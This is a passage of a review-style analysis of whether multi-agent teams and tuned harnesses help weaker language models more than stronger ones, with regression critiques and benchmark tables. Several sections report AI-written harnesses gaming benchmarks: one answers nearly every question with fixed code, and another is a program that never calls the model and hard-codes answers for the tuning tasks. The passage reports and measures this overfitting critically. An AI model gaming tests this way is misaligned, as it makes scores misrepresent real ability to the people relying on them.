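The corrected p-value of 0.004 is for the baseline term alone. Its coefficient is positive (0.250), which means only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. This term cancels when we subtract the single agent's predicted score from the team's, so it can't show that the gain falls. Saturation depends on the interaction between the baseline and the number of agents. The p-value for that interaction was also 0.004 before the correction, which may have added to the confusion, but it was 0.105 afterward, so Yang and Shi are right about this term.

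The first version gave stronger evidence for this interaction, with a coefficient of −0.408 (p < 0.001). Adding two benchmarks shrank the coefficient to −0.236. The journal version, Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". It names the third term in the table as an effect that survives the correction. That term could indirectly lend some support to saturation, because teams amplify errors more than single agents do. If amplified errors do more damage at high baselines, teams will lose more there.

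Even the corrected p-values are rough because there are only six benchmarks. With so few clusters, corrections of this kind more often make p-values too small than too large, although Kim and colleagues describe theirs as conservative.

It is also unclear whether S is each model's own baseline or the benchmark average. Kim and colleagues describe it as varying within benchmarks, which suggests each model's own score. In that case, P and S are the same number in every single-agent configuration, including chance error, while a team's score has its own error. Noise alone can then produce a negative interaction, for the same reason that it can when a noisy baseline is subtracted. However, adding S to the regression raised the share of variance explained only from 42.8% to 42.9%, which would be surprising if S were each model's own score. If S is the benchmark average, it takes only six values,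 and the interaction compares kinds of task instead of strong and weak models.

### The rule on six benchmarks

The next table compares the rule with the average results on each benchmark. It shows the gain from the best and worst team designs, in percentage points. The averages for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench include an extra model, Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best design | Worst design |
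|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +2.9 | Independent, −11 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +0.6 | Centralized, −6.7 |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, +28.2 | Independent, +20 |
| SWE-bench Verified (issue repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −1.1 | Independent, −7.8 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −22.2 | Independent, −39.8 |
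| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +3.5 | Independent, −7 |

The rule correctly predicts whether the best team design beats a single agent on five of the six benchmarks, all except Workbench. But it predicts the size of the gain poorly. The three lowest baselines are within about 3 points of one another, yet the best team added 28 points on one of those benchmarks, Finance Agent (a relative improvement of 80.8%), and less than 1 point on another, Terminal-Bench. A line fitted to the best gains against baseline scores on all six benchmarks has a slope of −0.6. Without Finance Agent and PlanCraft, the slope is almost exactly zero.

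Besides their baselines, those two benchmarks differ in how well their tasks can be divided among agents. In Finance Agent, a single agent searches the news, then company filings, then other sources, and often explores none of them thoroughly. A team can search them at the same time. Crafting an item in PlanCraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite onto the grid and crafts the wall. The centralized team had one agent research the recipe, although the lookup is immediate, and another check the inventory, which every agent can see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

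Kim and colleagues accept that a team's benefit depends on whether the task divides into separate parts. With only six benchmarks, this explains the averages at least as well as the baseline does. The company-level results for Finance Agent also support this explanation. OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone, slightly above the threshold, yet reached 79% in a centralized team. The company figures do not average to the overall score, so they may cover only some of the models.

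### Twenty tasks per model

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with eight models on each, giving 16 model-benchmark pairs. They took the best of the four designs for each pair, and the rule correctly predicted whether its gain was positive or negative in 15 of the 16. Each pair has only 20 tasks, so the 95% interval for a single score typically extends 20 points either way.

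Taking the best of four noisy scores makes a gain more likely in every cell. This makes the rule look more accurate in the nine cells with baselines below 45%. It makes the rule look less accurate in the other seven, yet the best team still scored below the baseline in six of them. The check is therefore better evidence that teams harm strong agents than that they help weak ones. The next table avoids this bias by averaging the four designs.

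| Model | SWE-bench Verified, alone | Average of four teams | Terminal-Bench, alone | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 31% | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 44% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 53% | 45% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 45% | 25% | 30% |
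| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 66% | 60% | 44% |

With these averages, the rule is right in 13 cells, including all eight on SWE-bench Verified. The slope of gain on baseline is −0.58 on SWE-bench Verified and −0.53 on Terminal-Bench, but noise in the baseline could explain much more of the Terminal-Bench slope. Baselines on SWE-bench Verified range from 5% to 75%, so noise could produce a slope no steeper than about −0.13. On Terminal-Bench, six of the eight models scored between 15% and 30%, so noise could produce a slope as steep as −0.46.

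The results on SWE-bench Verified are therefore evidence that weaker models gained more from teams on the same tasks. This pattern holds on any scale for measuring success, because the weakest models improved and the strongest got worse. But the step limit may explain it more than coordination does. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, Qwen models took 36 to 38 steps on a similar repair benchmark. If the limit of 10 steps applied here, a weak model working alone might often have run out of steps, while a team had several times as many.

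Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks. All three score 75 on the general capability index, but their baselines differ.

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The gain was smaller for models with higher baselines, even though their index was the same. A baseline on the same kind of task may predict the gain better than general capability does, but the evidence is thin. Each baseline has a standard error of about 5 points, so the models' true baselines could be much closer together than the measured ones. The regression was also wrong about the best design for all three models. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best, at 56%, but that team scored between 39% and 44%.

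The general index is a doubtful measure of agent ability, because its correlation with the models' average single-agent score across the six benchmarks was only 0.45. Using that average as the capability measure improved the regression's fit, but the average includes the same single-agent scores that the regression predicts.

### Teams that serve customers

Yang and Shi tested whether the 45% rule holds when agents deal with customers. None of the benchmarks behind the rule includes a user. They cite several studies in which the benefit of a team shrinks as models improve, and one in which small models were too weak to collaborate. They published their plan in advance and used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer. The agent has to follow a written policy while it changes database records for airline or retail customers, or helps telecom customers fix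 a device that they can also operate themselves.

The single agent was the benchmark's standard agent. The team was centralized, with three agents built from the same model. An orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. Each system attempted 50 tasks in each domain, three times per task. Including additional tests, the study covers about 7,950 conversations.

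Thirteen combinations of model and domain passed the mechanical checks for faults such as calls cut short by a token limit. In the table, the first number is the single agent's success rate and the second is the team's gain in percentage points.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 43%, +3 | 68%, −23 | 33%, −13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75%, −17 | 76%, −28 | 77%, −11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79%, −16 | 77%, −36 | 34%, −22 |
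| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, −25 | 80%, −55 | 91%, −81 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | | | 95%, −71 |

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations, by more than chance would explain. In the other, GPT-5 nano on airline tasks, the team did slightly better, with an interval from −7 to +13 points. The main analysis leaves out Qwen3.5-4B, and the weighted mean effect across its 12 combinations was −28 points (95% interval −44 to −12).

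The 45% rule correctly predicts whether the team does better or worse than the single agent in 10 of the 12 combinations whose baseline is clearly above or below the threshold. All 10 are above it, where the rule predicts a loss. The other two, both on telecom tasks, are below it, where the rule predicts a gain, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Always predicting a loss would have been correct for all 12 combinations.

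One result changed when GPT-4.1 played the simulated customer. GPT-5 nano's baseline on airline tasks fell to 37%, and the team gained 10 points (interval +1 to +19). This fits the rule, but it is one of many comparisons, and the difference from the original gain could be due to chance.

The team may have had little to fix. Yang and Shi expected the policy advisor to prevent wrongful changes to the database, but single agents made such changes in only 55 of 1,950 conversations. Turning all 55 into successes would have raised the average success rate by less than 3 percentage points. The team still made wrongful changes in 43 conversations, and the number of conversations that failed because the agent never made a required change rose from 126 to 268.

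### Does the loss grow with capability?

Yang and Shi tested whether the effect depends on capability by relating the gain in each domain to their index, the model's single-agent score in the other two domains. The slope was −0.41, so the gain from working in a team was about 4 points lower for a model that scored 10 points higher on the index. The 95% interval (−1.51 to +0.68) includes both negative and positive slopes, so even the direction of the relationship is uncertain.

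When each model's own baseline replaced the index, the slope was steeper, at −0.55 (interval −1.16 to +0.06), probably in part because of coupling. The baselines have a typical standard error of about 5 points and a standard deviation of about 20, which would produce a false slope of up to about −0.07. The false slope could be larger here because the regression first removes differences between model families and domains, leaving less real variation in the baselines.

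The index also changes which cases count as weak. Both combinations with baselines clearly below 45% had an index above 45%, because the models did better outside telecom. The only combination with an index below 45% was GPT-5 nano on retail tasks, where the team lost 23 points.

The interval is wide mainly because the results vary so much between domains. Gemini 3 Flash lost 25 points on airline tasks and 81 on telecom tasks, though its index was similar for both, at about 86% and 80%. Repeating the same tasks would not narrow the interval much. A better test would need more models and domains.

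### The token ceiling

Yang and Shi limited how much the team could write in each conversation, but not how much the single agent could. The limit was four times the 75th percentile of what the single agent wrote with the same model in the same domain. Conversations in which the team reached the limit account for about three quarters of its average loss.

This ceiling may account for some of the downward slope by making stronger models seem to lose more. A model that works concisely alone gets a small budget as part of a team, even though the orchestrator also has to write plans and instructions. On telecom tasks, GPT-5 nano's team could write 300,000 tokens per conversation and reached that limit in 15% of them, while Gemini 3 Flash's team could write only 36,000 and reached its limit in 68%.

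Yang and Shi removed the ceiling for the three combinations with the lowest baselines. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's loss of 22 points on telecom tasks disappeared, although the team then wrote 5.5 times as much as the single agent. GPT-5 nano still lost 10 points on telecom tasks and scored about the same as the single agent on airline tasks. The ceiling therefore does not explain why the team failed to help where the rule predicts a gain. Nobody ran the stronger models without the ceiling, so their large losses could be mostly due to it.

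The single agent also kept its lead when its output was capped. In two combinations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Yang and Shi capped both systems' output at the 75th percentile of what the single agent normally produced. The single agent's score fell by 4 points in one combination and 7 in the other, but it still beat the team by 27 and 24 points, respectively.

### An orchestrator without the tool definitions

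Only the database agent could see the tool definitions, so the orchestrator had to give orders without knowing exactly which actions were available. Of the orchestrator's 2,744 orders to change a record, the database agent carried out 25% exactly as written and refused or redirected 41%. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist, and 19% used the wrong argument names. The plan required at least 90% to be carried out exactly as written.

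Yang and Shi later showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, and 13 of 18 orders went through unchanged. They did not repeat the main experiment with this fix. Their results therefore show that this team did worse than a single agent, but a better-built team might trail a single agent by less or even outperform it. The flaw could also affect models unequally, since a stronger model might guess the tool names better, or its database agent might reject more bad orders.

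### The same planning in a single context

Another test helps show how far these losses apply to other harnesses. Yang and Shi built a single agent with the same token limit as the team. It follows the team's routine of planning, checking the policy and reviewing the next action, but keeps everything in one context.

| Success rate | Standard single agent | Single agent with planning and review | Team |
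|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The single agent with planning and review did not differ detectably from the standard agent in any of the three cases, and it clearly did better than the team on both sets of telecom tasks. The team therefore did worse on those tasks because it divided the work or because its orchestrator, unlike the single agent, could not see the tool definitions, and not because of the extra planning. So a team's loss is poor evidence that a planning harness with one shared context would also lower a model's score.

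Planning and review did not clearly help these models either, although their low baselines left room to improve. This suggests that a low baseline alone is not enough for a harness to help. The test included no case with a high baseline, so it cannot show whether the effect of planning changes with capability.

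## Harnesses written for a particular model

Most of the comparisons so far gave every model the same harness. But developers usually write a harness while watching one model work, adding warnings about that model's mistakes and tools that suit its habits. Another model then gets warnings it doesn't need and none about its own mistakes, so its gain can be too small for reasons unrelated to capability.

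*Reinforcement Building* (2026) swapped automatically built harnesses between models on SEC-bench, a benchmark of software security tasks. Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points from the harness built for it and 24.5 from one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell by 12.2 points in the Muse-Glimmer harness, although the model did better in its own.

A harness tuned with one model can also help others. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex, which gained 8.4 points, and gave it unchanged to six other models. All six improved, by 3.8 to 23.3 points, though the test had only 18 tasks. A model also does not always do best in its own company's harness. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it solved five more of the 63 tasks in OpenHands than in Claude Code.

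Tuning a separate harness for each model removes the bias, but it changes the question. Let S(m, h) be the success rate of model m in harness h, and let h₀ be the baseline harness. A study with a shared harness h measures S(m, h) − S(m, h₀), the gain from one particular piece of software. A study that tunes the harness to each model tries to find

max over h of S(m, h) − S(m, h₀),

which is how much the model could gain at best. Nobody can try every harness, so the measured gain also depends on who wrote the harness and how long they searched. The two questions can have different answers. A weak model might gain nothing from a long shared workflow that it can't follow, and a lot from a short harness written around its usual mistakes.

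### Strong models writing for weaker ones

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a "builder" model wrote a harness for a weaker "target" model. The builder got 195 labelled example questions and a way to call the target. It could write any program around the target, test it on the examples and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. The 195 examples may be among the 3,900, but memorising them all would add less than 3 points.

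The target was GPT-5.4-mini in 57 of the 72 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the other 15. Five builders wrote harnesses for both targets in the same coding environment, three times for each target. The table shows their average gains in percentage points.

| Builder | GPT-5.4-mini (baseline 48.8%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (baseline 76.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2 | 16.2 |
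| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.5 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| Grok-0.1 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | 26.9 | 11.0 |

The weaker target gained more with every builder. *AI4AI at Test-Time* attributes this to headroom, proposing that a harness recovers ability the target has but doesn't use reliably, so it helps most where there are many correctable errors. Across builders, benchmarks and targets, the gain correlated at 0.75 with the share of questions the target got wrong at baseline.

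| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini baseline | Gain | Gemini 3.5 Flash baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | +39 | 49% | +42 |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | +16 | 82% | −4 |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | +28 | 75% | +9 |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | +24 | 98% | −2 |

The BigToM results support the headroom explanation, because the two targets started level and gained about the same, even though Gemini is much stronger on the other three benchmarks. Noise in the baseline explains little of the correlation, since each benchmark has at least 600 questions. But the correlation is based on only two targets and eight baselines.

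Some of the best harnesses hardly used the target model, which makes the idea of recovered ability harder to accept. One written by Opus 4.7 answered nearly every question with fixed code and scored 87.9%. One written by GPT-5.5 answered 99% of the questions that way and scored 90.3%. A harness that answers the questions itself gives every target the same final score, so the gain is that score minus the baseline. The slope of the gain on the baseline is then exactly −1, regardless of the targets' ability.

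### Fixed and broken items

*AI4AI at Test-Time* counts how many wrong answers each target's best harness corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. The baseline numbers of right and wrong answers in this table are estimates from the published scores.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at baseline | about 1,940 | about 990 |
| Fixed by the harness | 1,717 (88%) | 772 (78%) |
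| Right at baseline | about 1,960 | about 2,910 |
| Broken by the harness | 105 (5%) | 63 (2%) |
| Net change | +1,612 (41 points) | +709 (18 points) |

If a harness fixes a share f of the errors and breaks a share b of the correct answers, a model with baseline p gains

f(1 − p) − bp.

Gemini answered about 75% of the questions correctly at baseline. If its harness had fixed the same share of wrong answers and broken the same share of correct ones as GPT-5.4-mini's, it would have added 22.3 points and lost 4.0. The net gain would have been 18.3 points, almost exactly what Gemini actually gained. Gemini gained 23 points less than GPT-5.4-mini, about the difference expected from a harness that worked equally well on both models.

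With these shares, the formula gives a gain of zero at a baseline of f / (f + b), or about 94%, and a loss above that. This fits Gemini's small loss on MuMA-ToM, where its baseline was 98%. Across the five builders and four benchmarks, the harnesses lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 cases and never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's.

Some items were probably fixed by luck. BigToM and MMToM-QA questions have two possible answers, so replacing one guess with another would fix half of the errors and break half of the correct answers. GPT-5.4-mini's baseline on MMToM-QA is 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a harness that picked answers at random would have gained 9 points.

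### Models that tune their own harness

In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models improved their own harnesses, starting from a short prompt with file and shell tools. In each round, the model attempts a set of held-in tasks, and software groups its failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits to the harness. An edit is kept only if it raises the number of successes on the held-in tasks or on a held-out set, without lowering it on the other. The model never sees its runs on the held-out tasks.

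The table gives success rates on the held-out tasks, with two attempts at each. AppWorld tests whether an agent can operate simulated apps, such as a payment service.

| Benchmark (held-out tasks) | Model | Baseline | Tuned | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (21) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% | 38.1% | 14.3 |
| | MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% | 21.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 14.3 |
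| SWE-bench Verified (33) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.2% | 39.4% | 21.2 |
| | MiniMax M2.5 | 34.8% | 40.9% | 6.1 |
| | GLM-5 | 48.5% | 50.0% | 1.5 |
| AppWorld (90) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.0% | 44.4% | 24.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 41.1% | 77.8% | 36.7 |
| | MiniMax M2.5 | 45.6% | 55.0% | 9.4 |

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark where the gain falls steadily as the baseline rises, with a slope of about −0.7. With 33 tasks, noise alone could produce a slope as steep as about −0.3. On Terminal-Bench, the weakest and strongest models each gained six more successes in 42 attempts. On AppWorld, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar baselines, but GLM-5 gained almost four times as much.

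Which model benefited most also depends on the measure. Across held-in and held-out tasks combined, GLM-5 had the largest gain in points, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the largest relative gain, 132%, from 22.5% to 52.2% on the same benchmark.

In the AppWorld records, the gain from a harness seems to depend on how many of a model's failures a short rule can prevent. Two models with the same baseline can differ greatly in this, which may be why baseline predicts so little. In one payment task, GLM-5 read only the first page of a list of transactions and gave a written answer when the task called only for an action. Its tuned harness includes rules to read every page and to distinguish requests for action from requests for information. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote nearly the same two rules for itself but reached only 44% on the held-out tasks, compared with GLM-5's 78%.

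The held-out results are used to choose which edits to keep, so the held-out tasks are not an independent test. The rule rejects any edit that lowers the held-out score, which made a final harness very unlikely to score below the baseline. It can also keep edits that scored well by chance. The improvement in all nine pairs is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although chance can't explain gains of 24 and 37 points on 90 tasks.

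### Writing a harness and using one

When a model tunes its own harness, its gain depends on both how well it writes harnesses and how well it uses them. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having nine models write harnesses for the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The nine models could test their harnesses on 160 tasks. The study then froze each harness and scored it on 448 other tasks.

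DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 29.7% in the starting harness, which had little more than a shell. A harness written by Gemma-4-31B raised its score by 6.2 points, and one written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 16.6, close to the 17.8-point gain from harnesses built by human engineers. Nearly all of the improvement came on search tasks, for which the models built tools to search the web and read pages. Scores on office tasks changed by between −0.6 and +3.3 points.

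These differences between writers may be somewhat exaggerated. Huang and colleagues used 12 trial harnesses to find tasks where results depended on harness quality, and kept only those tasks. Four models wrote the trial harnesses, and three of those models then took the top three places. Each writer also had only one run.

In a smaller test, two of the writers each wrote harnesses for three users.

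| User | Baseline | Gain, harness by Qwen3.7-Max | Gain, harness by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9% | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7% | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0% | 4.7 | 10.4 |

When the same model wrote the harness, the stronger model using it gained less. The drop to 4.7 points comes mostly from one group of general tasks, where Qwen3.7-Max's harness lowered GLM-5.2's score from 73.4% to 46.9%. Without that loss, the overall gain would have been about 10 points, and the gains in both columns would decline only slightly.

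Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, found that it hardly mattered which model wrote the harness. They compared seven writer models by the average gain of three models that used their harnesses, and the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The smallest writer, Qwen3.5-9B, came first on SkillsBench, a set of 86 varied tasks. For one data-processing task that an Opus agent had failed, Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote instructions with the same five steps, and the agent solved the task with either version.

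The two studies probably disagree because they gave the writers different amounts of freedom. In the study by Lin and colleagues, writers could edit "skills" (written procedures that an agent can load) and, on one benchmark, prompts and memory, but not tools. Writers in Evo-Bench could program new tools, and those in *AI4AI at Test-Time* could replace the target with code. Average gains for GPT-5.4-mini in *AI4AI at Test-Time* ranged from 7.5 points with Grok-0.1 as the writer to 38.7 with GPT-5.5. The writer's coding environment seems to matter less. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), writers did better in their own company's coding agent than in OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons, and better than in mini-SWE-agent in 6 of 20.

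For each model that uses a harness, Lin and colleagues report the best gain across three models that wrote harnesses. They also measured how often each model loaded a skill on SkillsBench and how often it followed the skill, as judged by a model. MCP-Atlas tests the use of tools from many services.

| User | SWE-bench Verified baseline | Gain | MCP-Atlas baseline | Gain | Runs that loaded a skill | Loaded runs that followed it |
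|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 3.6% | 1.0 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 25.0% | 4.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 28.0% | 7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 42.4% | 3.6 | 79% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 54.0% | 3.2 | 96% | 73% |
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 61.0% | 3.6 | 96% | 76% |

Models of middling capability gain the most points on both benchmarks, and Lin and colleagues conclude that weak models can't use the harness while strong ones have little left to gain. The last two columns are direct evidence for the claim about weak models. In one run, Qwen3-32B chose the right skill but requested it in a form the harness rejected. In another, it loaded a skill for making an audiobook, hit an error on the first step and never tried the alternatives the skill listed.

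The peak is less convincing because Qwen3-32B's baselines are so close to zero. In log-odds, Qwen3-32B gained 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as Qwen3-235B (0.94) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.71), while the three Claude models gained 0.11 to 0.15. On that scale there is no dip at the weak end, and gains seem to shrink as base capability rises. The pattern on MCP-Atlas is similar but weaker. On SkillsBench, Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1 points from a baseline of 5.8%, while Qwen3-235B gained 1.1 from 4.7%.

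A stronger model can gain less than a weaker one from a given harness but more from tuning its own, because it writes a better harness. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) found that when models rewrote their own harnesses, the stronger model in each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker model in its family, ended 9.2 points below its starting score. Its harness was deleting history that it needed, which made runs longer. Luna mistook the long runs for useless repetition and changed the harness to delete even more history.

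### Tuning to the test

Tuning a harness on the test tasks can raise the score without making the model any better at the work. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness-Delta Attribution* with three automatic tuning methods and 11 models. They disabled the benchmark-specific shortcuts they found in each tuned harness and counted the resulting drop in score as overfitting. They also gave the original harness as much computation as the tuned one used and counted any rise in score as the effect of computation. At most, the rest of the gain is general improvement. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and computation for 14%.

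Overfitting can create a perfect inverse relation between a model's baseline and its gain from a harness. On ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, all five models reached 100% on the tasks used for tuning, so each model's gain was 100 minus its baseline. Two models gained 100 points, two gained 60 and 64, and the largest model gained 38. The harness for the smallest model was a 503-line program that never called the model and included a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found.

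Testing on held-out tasks, which the harness's writer never sees, exposes memorised answers. In five of the 21 cases, the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, and all five involved models with at least 8 billion parameters. These models had gained 8 to 38 points on the tuning tasks, so tuning to the test can also hide an inverse relation between a model's capability and how much a harness helps it.

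Held-out tasks from the same benchmark may still share its quirks. A table of likely places for objects would help with new ALFWorld chores, but not in a house arranged differently. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a tuned classification harness that chose its prompt by the number and average length of the labels. On three new sets of questions, this harness was 6 to 11 points less likely than the original to produce at least one correct answer in 64 tries.

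Testing on held-out tasks also doesn't correct for extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 to compare tuning the harness with trying each task five times. Both methods had access to the tests that grade the work, and the five-attempt method used them to pick a successful attempt.

| Model | Baseline | Gain from a tuned harness | Gain from five attempts |
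|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9% | 0.5 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 2.7 | 11.2 |

The weakest model gained the least from tuning and the most from extra attempts, though all three tuning gains are small enough to be due to chance. A harness that retries until the tests pass would therefore produce larger gains for weaker models on these tasks, even if its design were no better than the original.

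## Leaderboards and statistical separation of model and harness

Public leaderboards contain far more combinations of model and harness than any single experiment. When one model appears in two harnesses on the same benchmark, its scores can be compared to see how results differ between the harnesses. But these comparisons were not designed as experiments, and on most leaderboards teams choose the model, harness and budget, and decide whether to publish the result.

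### What distorts a public comparison

Most of the model-harness pairs we would need are missing. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, covering 111 models and 65 harnesses. Of those models, 93 appear in only one harness, so they can't be used to compare harnesses. If we keep only models with at least two harnesses and harnesses with at least two models, 35 runs remain, from ten models and ten harnesses.

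Selective submission can distort the pairs that do exist. If teams that try their harness on a new model submit the result only when it beats the public baseline, the leaderboard shows only positive gains. This exaggerates small gains more than large ones, because a harness with a large true gain nearly always beats the baseline and gets submitted. So if strong models do gain less, the leaderboard understates the decline.

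Budgets also vary. One team may allow a single attempt per task, while another generates several patches and picks one. Some leaderboards filter by cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Companies also tune their harnesses to their own models. A later model usually runs in a more mature version of a harness and is more familiar with similar tasks.

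The Holistic Agent Leaderboard avoids some of these problems by running the models itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, all on shared infrastructure. In earlier published work, only two of those benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness. Central testing doesn't catch every fault in advance, though. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one customer-service harness after discovering a data leak through its logs.

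### Claude models on SWE-bench Verified

Hu and colleagues took matched results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard before running their own experiments. The table shows each harness's gain over mini-SWE-agent in percentage points. "Tools" is the leaderboard's name for one of the harnesses.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (baseline) | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
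| SWE-agent | +9.6 | +4.1 | |
| OpenHands | +13.6 | +5.5 | |
| Tools | +10.4 | +7.5 | +5.6 |

All three gains shrink as the model improves. They also shrink in log-odds, where the OpenHands gain falls from 0.57 to 0.25, so the limits of the percentage scale don't explain the pattern.

The results for the three harnesses are not independent evidence, however, because every gain in the first column subtracts the same baseline score. If that score was low by chance, all three gains are too large. Scores from repeated runs on this benchmark typically have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the change in a gain from one model to the next has a standard error of about 3 points. The 8-point fall for OpenHands is probably real, the 5.5-point fall for SWE-agent is borderline, and the first fall for Tools, about 3 points, could easily be due to chance.

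The shared baseline is also hard to check. Bulut examined a Claude 3.7 Sonnet run in mini-SWE-agent with the same reported score, 52.8%, and found that its task-by-task file marks 89.8% of the tasks as unresolved. Bulut concluded that the file was broken and excluded the run. Hu and colleagues' table doesn't list the number of attempts or the cost of each run, so part of the larger gains could come from extra computation. In their own experiment on issue repair, which held more of these conditions fixed, the narrowing was weaker.

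### Thirteen models in their makers' harnesses

Ramp, a business software company, ran coding models both in their makers' own harnesses and in a generic one that offers only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares the differences between the two with each model's score on an index of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The next table shows the three models that lost the most in the generic harness and the three that lost the least.

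| Model | Capability index | Generic harness | Own harness | Gain from own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 42.6% | 52.4% | 9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 55.4% | 64.4% | 9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 60.6% | 70.4% | 9.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 71.2% | 67.8% | −3.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.0% | 73.4% | 0.4 |

The relation is weaker across all 13 models that micjm plotted than among these six extremes. The index accounts for 30% of the variation in gain across the 13 (R² = 0.30, p = 0.051), compared with about 54% among the six alone. The correlation between index and gain across the 13 is about −0.55, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.85 to zero. An inverse relation is likely in these data, but its strength is very uncertain. Coupling can't explain the relation, because the index comes from an outside source.

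A model's maker may matter as much as its capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each gained 9.8 points from the company's harness, although one has twice the index of the other. The two Anthropic models gained little or nothing. Terra and Meta's Muse Wonder are one index point apart, but their gains are at opposite ends of the range. Since each company has its own harness, a small gain could mean that the model is strong or that its maker's harness adds little beyond a command line.

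### CORE-Bench Hard

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published computational research. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) reports HAL results on this benchmark from May 2026 for three Claude models in two harnesses, CORE-Agent and Claude Code. In these results, the newer models gained more from the change of harness.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
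|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% | 17.8 | 25% |
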